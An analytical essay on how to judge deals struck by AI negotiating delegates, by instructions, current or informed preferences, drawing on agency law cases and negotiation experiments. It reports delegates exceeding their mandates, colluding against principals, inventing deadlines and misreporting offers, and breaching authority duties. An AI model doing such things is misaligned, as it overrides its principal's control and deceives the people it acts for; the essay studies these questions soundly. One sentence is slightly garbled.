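# Should an AI delegate's deal be judged by its instructions or by its principal's informed preferences?

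## Delegates, mandates and the question of which yardstick to use

AI delegates are software systems, usually built around large language models, that bargain on behalf of a person or organisation, known as the principal. They negotiate refunds, rents, second-hand sales and supply contracts. Walmart already uses them for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Increasingly, a second delegate represents the other side. The principal then has to judge the result, and can compare it with the instructions it gave, what it wants, or what it would want if it knew more. The three comparisons give the same verdict on a simple purchase at a low price, but different verdicts on deals that look unusually favourable to the other side.

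Suppose an engineer tells her AI delegate to accept no less than $110 an hour for a 500-hour contract, and a manager tells his to fill that one contract and promise nothing beyond it. The delegates could settle at $110, but they agree on $100 an hour plus guaranteed follow-on work. The lower rate costs the engineer $5,000, but she dreads gaps between jobs and values the guarantee at $8,000. The manager saves $5,000 and puts the cost of the guarantee at $2,000. Each is $3,000 better off than under the plain contract, and each delegate has broken an instruction. One could call this good service, because the delegates improved on clumsy instructions, or collusion, because they traded away limits their principals had set.

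The trade resembles one in a real experiment. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In one, a delegate offered to drop its hourly rate to $100 in return for guaranteed follow-on work, which was not among the negotiable terms. They class this as misaligned behaviour, in the same table as invented deadlines and misreported offers. They also found that misaligned behaviour did not correlate with payouts. But the negotiations covered only an hourly rate and a contract length, so the payouts could not reflect whether either side would have welcomed a promise of further work. Whether the offer counts as misaligned depends on whether it is judged by the delegate's instructions or by its principal's informed preferences.

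### The vocabulary of delegated bargaining

The principal is the person or organisation the delegate bargains for. The engineer and the manager are both principals. Much of the literature calls the delegate an "agent", but in the law of agency an agent has duties, and how these apply to software is still unsettled.

A mandate is everything the principal has told the delegate it may, must or must not do. It can be very simple. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, gave each buyer's delegate a product description, a budget, an order to get the lowest price and a rule to reject anything over budget. Sellers' delegates had to stay above the wholesale cost. Some of the models, which are now old, broke even these limits. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, used a more detailed mandate with two thresholds. The delegate could accept a deal alone if it met the first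 threshold, could never accept one worse than the second, and had to ask about anything in between.

A reservation value is the worst terms a party would accept rather than walk away. Say a seller would sooner keep an old bicycle than let it go for less than $80, and a buyer would pay up to $120. Those are their reservation values, and every price in between is one that both could live with. Surplus is how much better a deal is for a party than its reservation value. At $95 the seller has a surplus of $15 and the buyer $25, and haggling over the price only moves dollars between them, because the total stays at $40. This is why negotiators guard their limits. Liu took a rule-based delegate that captured on average 70% of the available surplus and added a single sentence revealing its reservation value. Its surplus fell to zero. (Liu had scripted the counterparty to exploit such a slip without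 mercy, which real counterparties often fail to do.)

A joint gain is an increase in the two sides' combined surplus, usually from trading on issues they value differently. If the bicycle's buyer would pay $12 for delivery, and the seller, who passes her street anyway, puts his cost at $2, adding delivery raises their combined surplus from $40 to $50. A delegate has to be somewhat forthcoming to find such a trade, so friendliness towards the other side is weak evidence of whether it is serving its principal.

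Collusion against a principal is cooperation between delegates that leaves at least one of their principals worse off than faithful bargaining would have. Suppose the bicycle seller's delegate could have got $95 by bargaining faithfully, but the two delegates tell each other their principals' limits and agree on $82 to finish quickly. The seller's delegate has colluded against him, even though $82 is more than his reservation value of $80.

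Two related problems are distinct from this one. The first is weak bargaining. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) has a separate category, capitulation, for delegates that give up their principal's position under ultimatums or false urgency, which is poor bargaining rather than cooperation. The second is ordinary price-fixing, in which the cooperating parties serve their own principals at outsiders' expense. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, a case that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats as collusion that harms drivers.

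Researchers disagree about whether collusion must also be secret or deliberate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says the word generally refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, but defines AI collusion more broadly as unwanted cooperation, partly because intent is hard to ascribe to simple systems. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) starts from an earlier definition, under which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. It then focuses on the agents' actions instead of on who gains and who loses, and also requires the agents to communicate.

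The LessWrong post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* defends the sceptical view in its title. It points out that everyone regards themselves as the victim, so defining collusion by its victims does little to settle what counts. One commenter replied that collusion is a secret agreement, and the author gave two counterexamples. A surprise birthday party is secret, but nobody calls it collusion unless the guest of honour hated it. People did use the word for a group of OpenAI agents that had coordinated on a message board, although the agents rarely tried to hide from humans.

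Secrecy seems to me​

rit suspicion without being the heart of the matter, since two delegates could log every message in the open and still sell one of their principals short. That leaves the words "worse off" to carry the definition, and whether the engineer is worse off at $100 an hour depends on which of her wishes counts.

### Three preference standards

A deal meets the instruction standard if it keeps to the mandate as the principal stated it. It meets the current-preference standard if it fits what the principal now wants, as the delegate reasonably understands it. It meets the informed-preference standard if the principal would want it when fully informed and reasoning well.

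These distinctions come from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asked what an AI system should align with and separated six answers that people had been running together:

- instructions: the system does what I instruct it to do;
- expressed intentions: it does what I intend it to do;
- revealed preferences: it does what my behaviour shows I prefer;
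- informed preferences: it does what I would want if I were rational and informed;
- interests: it does what is objectively best for me;
- values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

The instruction standard and the informed-preference standard each match one item on this list. The current-preference standard draws on two, expressed intentions and revealed preferences, because a delegate learns what its principal wants from what she says and does. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which repeats Gabriel's list, reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since people's preferences can be misinformed, harmful or shaped by having had few options.

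Interests and values are secondary from here on. They limit what any delegate may do, since no principal's wishes would excuse fraud, but they seldom help decide whether $100 an hour with a guarantee beats $110 without one. Gabriel also wrote mainly about one person with one AI system. Delegated bargaining has two principals, so each standard applies to every deal twice, and a deal can meet it for one principal and fail it for the other.

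A formal model shows where the choice of standard enters. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, describe delegation as two games played with the same moves, one with the delegates' payoffs and one with the principals'. A control failure occurs when a delegate does not act in line with its principal's preferences. A cooperation failure occurs when the delegates work badly together. To measure how well a delegate's preferences match its principal's, they shift and rescale both utility functions, so that two functions expressing the same preferences become identical, and then compute

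alignment = 1 − ½ ‖û − u‖

where û is the principal's rescaled utility function, u is the delegate's, and the bars stand for a measure of distance. The result is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for exactly opposite ones.

The formula takes û as given. The current-preference and informed-preference standards would use different functions for û, so they could give the same delegate different scores. The instruction standard hardly fits the formula, because "no less than $110" separates permitted deals from forbidden ones without ranking the permitted ones. In these terms, the engineer's contract is a success of cooperation. Whether it is also a failure of control depends on how her preferences are interpreted. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) treats gaps between human preferences and AI choices as inevitable, and treats how AI systems should fill them as a design choice.

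### Outcome and conduct, foresight and hindsight

An evaluator can apply all three standards to the deal itself, but can also judge how the delegate reached it. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of delegates that schedule meetings and buy goods, scores the two separately. The outcome score is the share of the available value that the delegate won for its principal. The conduct score, which Microsoft calls due diligence, is the rate at which the delegate's choices match those of a fixed "reasonable agent" procedure, which gathers the relevant facts, opens with a favourable position and concedes only after trying better options. Microsoft separates the scores because outcome alone "conflates skill with luck". A delegate that accepts the first offer will get a good outcome score whenever that offer is good.

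| | Careless conduct | Diligent conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | Lucky | Robust |
| Poor outcome | Negligent | Ineffective |

Scoring conduct as well as price separates models that would look much the same on price alone. In the buying tasks, GPT-4.1 was negligent 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were ineffective in roughly 90% of cases, meaning they bargained diligently but still got bad prices. The conduct score has a weakness too, because somebody has to decide what a reasonable delegate does. Microsoft's procedure always pushes for the principal's best terms, and Microsoft concedes that pushing too hard can damage a relationship the principal cares about.

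Some failures are obvious whichever standard is used. In 9,840 negotiations between delegates, Liang and Xu counted contracts that lost money for one party. The weakest tier of models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the strongest tier never. Failures of conduct may be harder to eliminate. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, with their reasoning switched off or turned low, against duties from US agency law. Of the agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one duty, including some on acceptable terms. If a delegate closed a deal without asking, in the range where it had to ask first, Liu recorded a breach of authority however good the price. Fiduciary law, which governs people who act for others, also gives great weight to conduct and consent.

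A delegate acts on what it knows, but the principal judges it later, often knowing more. In 30% of Liu's situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through, and Liu counted a deal as a breach if it met the old limit but not the new one. That is fair if the delegate had received the new limit before it closed the deal. Otherwise, the delegate is being judged on information it didn't have. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market among employees, one delegate bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. If his short intake interview hadn't revealed this, the purchase was reasonable when the delegate made it, even though it turned out to be a mistake.

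In the informed-preference standard, full information means the facts that existed when the delegates struck the deal, including facts that neither the principal nor the delegate knew. It does not include how the purchase later turned out. A buyer who knows that one machine in five breaks down each year is well informed, even though she cannot tell whether hers will break down.

### Ana's espresso machine

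Ana runs a café. She tells her delegate to buy a new espresso machine of a named model for no more than $5,000. The seller also offers a three-year service contract, which Ana's instructions don't mention. Ana does not know how often this model breaks down. If she did, she would value the machine less and the service contract more.

| | Worth to Ana on her current preferences | Worth to Ana if she knew the breakdown rate | Cost to the seller |
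|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | $5,600 | $5,100 | $4,400 |
| Three-year service contract | $900 | $1,400 | $300 |
| Both together | $6,500 | $6,500 | $4,700 |

The machine and the contract together are worth $6,500 to her whether or not she knows the breakdown rate. If she knows it, she values the machine $500 less and the contract $500 more.

A diligent delegate could buy the machine alone for $4,600, which is the baseline for faithful bargaining. At that price, the seller gets a surplus of $200, and Ana gets $1,000 on her current preferences or $500 on her informed ones, meaning those she would have if she knew the breakdown rate. Adding the service contract would create a joint gain of $600 on her current preferences or $1,100 on her informed ones, and the price would determine how she and the seller share it. Her $5,000 limit is below her reservation value for the machine by $600 on her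 current preferences and by $100 on her informed ones.

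## The case for judging by the instructions given

People who would judge a deal by the instructions argue that the decision belonged to the principal. The engineer told her delegate to take no less than $110 an hour, and it took $100. She came out $3,000 ahead, but nobody asked her whether she would accept the lower rate. She may have had a reason for the floor that she never mentioned, such as another client who pays $110 and would hear about a discount. Even if she had no good reason, on this view the floor was hers to set.

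The argument from hidden reasons gets weaker as delegates learn more about their principals, but the argument from authority does not. Even if a delegate understood the engineer's finances better than she did, the time it sold would still be hers. A right to decide would mean little if it lapsed whenever someone else could decide better. DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that the law treats an agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality, not a substitute for the principal.

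Stated terms are also easy for outsiders to check. An auditor who has the mandate and the contract can see that $100 is less than $110. But the auditor would have to take the engineer's word on whether the guarantee of follow-on work was worth $8,000 to her, and her answer might change once she had seen the work. This advantage is limited to terms like floors, deadlines and prohibitions, because nobody can check an instruction like "Get me a fair deal" by reading the contract.

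Principals also need to be able to rely on the limits they set. Suppose a firm has $500,000 in its purchasing account and sends out 100 delegates, each with a cap of $5,000. If every delegate goes 5% over its cap for something worth the money, the firm overdraws its account by $25,000. No single delegate could have seen the problem. Principals who expect delegates to overspend will pad their limits, saying $4,700 when they mean $5,000, and delegates that notice the padding will discount the limits further.

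The last argument concerns the other side, which needs to know what binds. The engineer's delegate gave up $5,000 in pay for a guarantee that the manager had told his own delegate not to give. If the manager can disown the guarantee while she remains committed to $100 an hour, she is $5,000 worse off than under the plain contract. Let *p* be the probability that the guarantee holds. Her expected gain is then

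$8,000*p* − $5,000

which is positive only if *p* is above 62.5%. A joint gain that depends on disobedience by both delegates is therefore less secure than it looks.

The law, however, can protect a counterparty even when a delegate exceeds its private mandate. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, the manager's delegate would have "apparent authority" to promise further work if the engineer reasonably believed that it could, and if that belief traced back to something the manager had said or done. The manager could not then use his private instruction as a defence against the engineer. The needs of counterparties are therefore a reason for principals to state publicly what their delegates may sign, and the manager could easily have announced that his could fill one contract only. They are a much weaker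 reason to judge deals by price limits, which principals have to keep secret if they want to bargain well.

### What the law protects

Under section 8.09 of the Restatement, an agent must act only within its actual authority and must comply with all lawful instructions from the principal. The duty to comply protects the instruction itself. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that the principal wishes it to act that way. That test protects the principal's authority over what happens, and the instruction is the main evidence of the principal's wishes. A delegate that had heard the engineer worry about gaps between jobs might argue that she wished for the trade, but it would still have to reconcile that with her instruction to accept "no less than $110".

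DeMott calls the duty to follow lawful instructions a distinguishing feature of agency law and illustrates its force with a case about a negotiated contract. A court held that the chief executive of Yahoo may have breached her duty by departing from the board's directives when she hired a second-in-command, and by keeping changes to his pay package from the board. An agent who exceeds its authority must indemnify the principal for any loss. The engineer could complain of a breach but, being $3,000 better off, would apparently have no loss to recover.

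Scholars disagree about the status of the duty of obedience. *Rediscovering the Duty of Obedience* presents it as the foundation of the better-known fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Faul and Kumaran, in *Unruly Boards*, would abolish it as a separate duty for nonprofit boards, where they find it impractical and largely redundant, though they too keep it as a principle underlying the other duties. Their objection has less force here because an AI delegate, unlike a nonprofit board, usually has a single living principal who can send it a new order.

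*Short v. Skipwith* (1806) shows how strict the duty can be. Chief Justice John Marshall, sitting as a circuit judge in Virginia, heard a dispute over an order to invest. William Short lived in France, and his friend Skipwith looked after his money in Virginia. In May 1787 Short wrote that he would like his income put into certificates of public debt, but he left the choice to Skipwith. Skipwith argued that the certificates were too risky, but he asked for definite orders and promised to obey them, whatever they were. Short sent them in four letters over the following winter, but Skipwith did not carry them out. In the spring of 1789 he stopped acting as Short's agent and passed the certificates, with most of the interest they had earned, to a Richmond merchant. The merchant invested the interest as ordered, but by then the price had risen considerably.

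Marshall held that the orders were positive and that Skipwith should have followed them. He allowed that departing from the first letter might have been justified, but only by strong circumstances, unknown to Short, that made it almost certain the public debt would not be soundly funded. Skipwith's honest opinion that certificates were a bad investment was not enough. So far, the case supports judging an agent by the instruction itself once the principal has made it firm.

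The remedies depended on more than whether Skipwith had disobeyed. He owed nothing for being slow, since Marshall wrote that a late handover of all the money would have satisfied the court. But Skipwith had failed to account for £51 16s. 10d., which Marshall presumed he had kept for himself, and had neglected to collect or hand over a debt. For these he had to repay Short in certificates, which had risen greatly in value, rather than in cash. He had also bought a private bond against orders. Marshall still held him liable for that purchase but, because Skipwith had meant it to benefit Short, charged him only the price and interest, which was much less than he would otherwise have owed.

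Marshall was blunter about motive in *Manella v. Barry*, from the same year, writing that an agent must answer for any injury that follows from departing from orders, "however fair may have been his motives". Yet he sided with the agent. Merchants importing tobacco into Spain had told Barry, an American, to ship it in his own name so that it would pass as neutral property. When war between America and France seemed close, the merchants' confidential representative told him to use a Genoese name instead. A British cruiser captured one of the cargoes, and the merchants sued. Marshall found that their own letter had told Barry to trust what the representative said, so he was obeying them when he followed the new direction. The case supports holding agents to their instructions, but most of the opinion is about what the instruction was and who had the power to change it.

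Lawyers' professional rules distinguish between ends and means. Under Model Rule 1.2(a), set out in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), a lawyer must abide by the client's decisions about objectives and consult the client about how to pursue them. The client also decides whether to settle, even if, like the client in *Refusing to Settle* (2012), they will not listen to the lawyer's advice. Since a settlement is a negotiated deal, this is probably the closest legal parallel to delegated bargaining. The rule protects the client's authority over the goal and over whether to accept a deal, but it does not make every remark about tactics a binding order. The comments in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* (2015) don't prescribe how to resolve disputes over means, though the lawyer can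 withdraw or the client can dismiss the lawyer. They also let a client authorise specific steps in advance. The lawyer can rely on that permission unless circumstances change materially or the client revokes it, which is roughly the position of a delegate with power to close a deal alone.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) is a stark example of the right to decide badly. Robert McCoy, on trial for three murders, insisted that he was innocent. His lawyer, Larry English, believed that admitting guilt offered the best chance of avoiding the death penalty, so he told the jury, over McCoy's repeated objections, that McCoy had committed the murders. The jury still returned three death verdicts. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial in a 6–3 ruling (Howe 2018, *Opinion analysis*).

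The Court accepted that English's strategy was a reasonable way to try to save McCoy's life. But McCoy might not have shared that aim. A defendant may care most about avoiding the shame of admitting that he killed members of his family, or may prefer a small hope of exoneration to life in prison. McCoy did not have to show that obedience would have led to a better verdict, because the error was taking the decision away from him. The Court distinguished an earlier case, *Florida v. Nixon*, in which the lawyer had explained a similar strategy and the client had neither approved nor objected.

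Under *McCoy*, the client decides the goal and the lawyer manages the trial. The rule is a constitutional one for criminal defendants, and Justice Alito, dissenting, thought such conflicts would be rare, according to the ABA Journal. Applying it to a price floor is awkward because the floor can be either a means or the goal. The engineer's $110 is a means if she wants a steady income, but it is the goal if she wants never to be known to work for less. An outsider cannot tell which from the mandate, so defending obedience by appeal to *McCoy* makes obedience somewhat harder to check, when being easy to check was what made it attractive.

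English law offers a case in which the agent received an order and hardly any goal. As Guildhall Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank plc* (2023) recounts, fraudsters persuaded Mrs Philipp to have her bank send £700,000, in two payments, to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, the UK Supreme Court held that a bank has a strict duty to carry out its customer's payment instructions, and that the wisdom of a payment is not the bank's concern. According to the court's own summary, the bank acts as the customer's agent when it pays. Mrs Philipp and the bank could have agreed that it would refuse payments when it suspected a trick, but nobody suggested that they had.

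*Philipp* upholds the instruction itself, but it also shows that strict obedience can lose the principal money. Linklaters, in *The Supreme Court weighs in on bank liability for APP fraud*, noted that reimbursement rules were already coming for some situations. Those rules would shift the loss without giving banks general permission to second-guess their customers. The case is a better guide for a delegate told to buy a named item at a named price than for one sent to bargain, because a payment order leaves almost nothing to judgement.

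### Where instructions run out

A bargaining mandate has to leave a great deal to the delegate's judgement. Sitkoff gives the standard explanation in *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors Under the Law of Agency*. A principal can almost never foresee everything that might happen, and writing instructions even for the things she does foresee would usually cost too much. Tight instructions also defeat the purpose of hiring an expert, who needs room to respond to changing conditions. Sitkoff's example is an investment adviser, whose client cannot say in advance how to manage a portfolio through unpredictable markets. A negotiation is similarly unpredictable because the other side makes proposals. The engineer did not mention follow-on work, and quite possibly it had not occurred to her that anyone would offer it.

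Instructions can also become outdated. Suppose the engineer sets her floor on Monday, and on Wednesday another job she was counting on falls through. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement of Agency, an agent's actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. This rule could stop the delegate from closing on Monday's terms, but it would not by itself allow the delegate to accept $100. The delegate would need a new instruction, which the principal can send whenever she likes. DeMott notes that such an instruction counts even when giving it breaches an earlier contract with the agent.

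Many stated limits are opening positions. People set stricter limits than they need, partly to discipline whoever bargains for them and partly because they have not thought hard about the true figure. A delegate that treats Ana's $5,000 cap as final will walk away from a seller who wants $5,100 for the espresso machine, even though, given her current preferences, she would gladly pay it. Defenders of obedience can accept this, because the delegate loses little by reporting the offer and asking Ana, as long as the offer stays open while she decides.

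A harder problem is the deal that keeps to the mandate and is still bad, since a floor or a cap does not rank the deals it permits. If the engineer's client would have paid $125 an hour and her delegate accepts $110 in its first message, she loses $7,500 over 500 hours, yet the deal passes. It passes even if the delegate was steered towards this client because the client pays the delegate's vendor a referral fee, unless she thought to forbid that. *McCoy* and *Short* are of little help, because both concern agents who broke limits their principals had set, whereas this delegate kept to its limits but did nothing useful within them.

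### Writing a better mandate

The natural reply is that the engineer should have written a better mandate. She could have told her delegate to:

- aim for $125 an hour, and give reasons for accepting anything below $118;
- keep her floor, and her worry about gaps between jobs, to itself;
- ask her before accepting a rate between $100 and $110, or any term other than rate and length.

This is a good reply, because under such a mandate the delegate would have brought her the offer of $100 with guaranteed work. She would presumably have accepted and received her $3,000 without her delegate disobeying her, though the manager's delegate would have needed a similar term. Her delegate would also have had to explain the lazy deal at $110. Much of the apparent conflict between obedience and good service comes from mandates that give the delegate no way to ask its principal.

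Asking the principal also takes far less time and effort than it did when the law took shape. Skipwith acknowledged Short's letter of 4 May 1787 three months later, on 4 August. An AI delegate can ask its principal a question in seconds, and can interview her beforehand about the terms most likely to come up. Sitkoff's argument rests on the difficulty of writing and updating instructions, so it should weaken as this becomes easier.

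Giving instructions still takes the principal's attention, which is now the scarce resource. Suppose a contract has five open terms with four options each, which makes 4⁵, or 1,024, possible packages. If the engineer valued each term separately, she could cover them all with a table of 20 numbers. But she would take a lower rate only in return for guaranteed work, so the value of one term depends on another, and the table can't represent what she wants. Ask-first bands also take time. A firm that negotiates 1,000 small contracts, with one question on every fifth contract and five minutes for each answer, spends about 17 hours answering. Someone who has approved 150 requests in a row may also not read the next one very carefully.

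Richer mandates are also harder to check. An auditor can see from the messages whether the delegate revealed the floor and whether it asked before entering the band, but it is harder to tell whether the delegate did all it could to reach the target. If it comes back with $112 and says that the client would not go higher, the engineer cannot easily find out whether this is true, and rereading the mandate will not help. Sitkoff describes a similar problem for a home seller, who can seldom tell whether a disappointing result reflects a lazy agent, an unrealistic asking price or a slumping market.

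In Sitkoff's own solution, express instructions govern the contingencies that are likely and important enough for the parties to write down. For everything else, a court can ask afterwards whether the agent acted loyally and competently in the principal's interests. He also thinks that specific rules need open-ended duties alongside them, because a disloyal agent can use a list of rules to work out how to get around them. Under this approach, the engineer's $110 floor would stay in force until she changed it, and whether $112 was a good price would be judged by some other standard.

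## The case for judging by what the principal now wants

Under the common law of agency, an agent must obey instructions, and should interpret them according to what it reasonably believes the principal would want at the time it acts. Deborah DeMott, who was the lead drafter of the Restatement of Agency, defends this rule in a 2014 chapter, *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions*. People who would judge a delegate's deal by what its principal now wants can therefore present their standard as established law. They think the engineer's $110 floor matters because it is good evidence of what she wants, and that her delegate should consider it together with the rest of the evidence.

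### Section 2.02 of the Restatement

Under section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's free law textbook *Agency* (2025), an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. Both depend on how the agent reasonably understands those words, conduct and objectives when it decides how to act.

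Under the section, if the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, that meaning determines whether the agent's understanding is reasonable. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instruction in context, including the agent's own fiduciary duty. The agent must infer the principal's objectives from what the principal has communicated and from the circumstances in which the agency relationship began.

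Giving priority to known meaning could decide the engineer's case. Suppose she had told her delegate beforehand that she counts everything a contract is worth to her, including security, as part of her rate. A guarantee worth $8,000, spread over 500 hours, adds $16 an hour, so by her count the deal pays $116 an hour, above her $110 minimum. But if she said only "no less than $110 an hour", a reasonable person would take her to mean the cash rate. Her remark that she dreads gaps between jobs would then be a good reason for the delegate to ask her about the trade rather than sign the deal.

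Under Section 2.02, an agent can also have less authority than its instructions seem to give. In one of the textbook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy first editions of gaming books, which lets Adam sign a purchase agreement. The seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school and has added a clause sending any claim over bullying in their school days to arbitration. Paul never told Adam to refuse such a clause, but no reasonable person would think that an order to buy books included permission to give up a trial about something else. The example follows a 2018 case in which a tax and estate-planning attorney signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form, and the court held that the attorney had no authority to sign it. AI delegates will often meet the same problem, since the other side can propose terms that neither mandate mentions.

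### Why the time of action governs

A principal may give an order on Monday that the agent carries out on Thursday. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) explains that the agent must interpret its instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. The principal could change Monday's order at any time without the agent's agreement, so an agent that insisted on Monday's wishes would be holding her to something she was free to drop. An executor's position differs because the person who wrote the will can no longer revise it. An agent's actual authority ends once it has notice that its principal has died.

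The rule also protects the agent, because a principal cannot rely on later regret or on a change of mind she kept to herself. DeMott writes that a principal's advance consent can still bind her during the agent's later negotiations, even to a deal she no longer wants. If the engineer privately decides on Wednesday that she wants $120 an hour, her delegate does nothing wrong by agreeing to $110 on Thursday. "What the principal now wants" therefore means what the delegate has reason to think she now wants.

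New information can change how an agent should carry out an order even when the principal never mentions the order again. Greenawalt's *From the Bottom Up* (1997) illustrates this with a housekeeper, Kent, whose employer, Georgia, sends him to a particular shop for beef to make soup. Georgia later becomes worried about her children's cholesterol and asks Kent to buy some foods that an article recommends, but she says nothing about the beef. Kent knows that beef is high in cholesterol, and once he is satisfied that chicken soup would be about as nourishing, he buys chicken. Greenawalt hesitates to call this compliance with the original order, but he does not think Kent has disobeyed it. A purchasing delegate could be in a similar position if its firm told it in March to use the cheapest supplier and in May that late deliveries were costing the firm customers.

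### The menagerie

DeMott's 2014 chapter tests the rule on the owner of a menagerie who acts through an agent. The owner says "Buy no more horses", and then a horse dies. The instruction could mean that the owner wants no further purchases or just doesn't want a larger herd, and the agent has to decide which from what it knows of the owner's reasons. If the stable was full, there is now room for a replacement, but the death changes little if the owner was tired of paying for hay.

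Buying is harder to justify if no horse has died and a dealer offers an excellent one at half price. Even if the agent is certain that refusing would be foolish, its opinion of the horse is not evidence of what the owner wants, and the owner presumably knew when giving the order that bargains come up. Unless the agent knows that the order was meant only to avoid high prices, it should report the offer rather than buy the horse.

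In another case, the owner gives the agent $100,000 to spend at its discretion, and the agent buys cobras. Nothing in the mandate excludes cobras, so the purchase meets the instruction standard. Under section 2.02, the agent's discretion covers how to serve the owner's objectives, and whether cobras do so depends on what the agent had reason to know. They might be an excellent purchase for an owner with an empty new reptile house, but the agent could hardly have believed that an owner who keeps gentle animals for visiting schoolchildren wanted them.

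By the same reasoning, the deal at $110 was a bad one, even though it followed the engineer's instructions. Her delegate could not reasonably have thought that she wanted it to accept her floor without trying for more.

An agent can even betray its principal while obeying orders exactly, as when, in a case DeMott considers, it also helps a rival. For instance, it might buy no more horses, as the owner ordered, but tip off a competing menagerie about the one at half price. The order to stop buying is no defence because, as DeMott writes in the later work, a principal's right to loyalty does not depend on whether the agent has fulfilled its other duties.

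DeMott and Greenawalt disagree about the last case, in which an agent selling an animal would like it to go to a charitable buyer, but the owner mildly prefers a different one. DeMott would have the agent follow the owner's preference, however mild, because the agent's role is to extend the owner's will, and its own admiration for the charitable buyer shouldn't affect the sale.

Greenawalt would allow the agent more room. He calls aims that only one party to an instruction holds "independent objectives." Greenawalt thinks improper ones should have no influence, but acceptable ones can decide the choice where the instruction is not specific. Suppose Georgia's usual shop has burned down, and Kent would go to Store Y if he considered only her aims. He would like to help the poor, hard-working owner of Store Z, whose hardship doesn't matter to Georgia. Since she never named a second choice, Kent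 need not treat her order as ruling out Store Z.

Greenawalt's view is less attractive for AI delegates than for a household, where an employer may be happy to let a trusted housekeeper do a small kindness when shopping. One model can act for many principals, so if it gave up $20 in each of 100,000 sales to favour buyers it considered deserving, it would transfer $2 million under a policy that none of the sellers had chosen. A seller who wants to favour charities can easily say so in the mandate. DeMott's argument seems stronger here, at least when the delegate knows which buyer its principal prefers.

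Greenawalt is more persuasive on how much an agent should trust its own judgement when it has to fill a gap. He lists four things that matter to Kent's choice:

- how specific Georgia's instructions were;
- how confident Kent is in his own judgement compared with hers;
- which of them both regard as the expert;
- how much the choice matters to Georgia's basic aims.

An AI delegate may know far more than its principal about some matters and far less about others. The engineer's delegate probably knows more than she does about market rates and when to make a counteroffer, so she would expect it to use its own judgment on both. It has no such advantage in knowing how much she fears a gap between jobs, and its skill as a negotiator gives it no special authority to decide what she should be willing to give up.

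He also describes a case where an agent should follow the literal words despite knowing they are wrong. A basketball coach shouts the number of one play but means another, and only one player, who knows the coach's habits, realises it. That player should still run the play the coach called, because the rest of the team will. The firm whose 100 purchasing delegates share one account has the same problem. It might gladly exceed the cap for a particular machine, but it also wants the delegates' combined spending to stay within its budget. On a careful reading of the firm's present wishes, each delegate should keep to its cap, as the instruction standard also requires.

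### Known wishes that the delegate thinks mistaken

The current-preference standard lets a delegate interpret its principal's wishes but not overrule them. Greenawalt illustrates this with another basketball example. A team is three points ahead with 24 seconds left, and the coach says, "Don't shoot; run out the clock." Cheryl receives the ball, unguarded, under the basket. If she reasonably and correctly believes that the coach was not thinking of a shot this easy, she can take it without disobeying. If she understands that the coach meant to rule out every shot, she disobeys by shooting, however sure she is that it will help the team win.

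Greenawalt leaves open whether disobedience like Cheryl's might sometimes be justified. The current-preference standard rules it out, at least for an ordinary commercial deal. A delegate that knows its principal wants to sell to her neighbour may tell her that a stranger would pay more, but if she still prefers the neighbour, it must follow her preference. It cannot call that preference a mistake and claim to be serving what she really wants.

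*Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), which DeMott discusses, shows why the principal's control is so important in law. California's elected officials had declined to defend a ballot measure against same-sex marriage, so its proponents tried to appeal in the officials' place, describing themselves as agents of the state. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the proponents answered to nobody and decided for themselves which arguments to make. They no doubt believed they were carrying out the voters' wishes, but the voters had no way to give them an order. A delegate that sets aside its principal's known wishes to follow its own theory of what is good for her puts itself in much the same position for that decision.

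### The rules AI developers have published

Companies that build AI delegates have written rules for interpreting requests. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Somebody who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, but somebody who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content rewritten.

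Anthropic calls these immediate desires and wants Claude to look beyond them. Claude should also consider a person's final goals. If it is asked to fix one bug, for example, it should point out any others it notices, though it need not fix them. It should also respect standards that people would not think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language they already use. In the engineer's negotiation, the final goal might be a steady income, and an unstated standard might be to avoid insulting a client she hopes to work for again.

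An explicit instruction limits all of this. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to do it the user's way. It should ask when a request is ambiguous and avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. Anthropic also tells Claude to give businesses the benefit of the doubt about unexplained orders. For instance, an airline might forbid its assistant to discuss the weather because customers could mistake its remarks for an official forecast of delays. By the same logic, a delegate should probably assume that there is some reason for a price floor.

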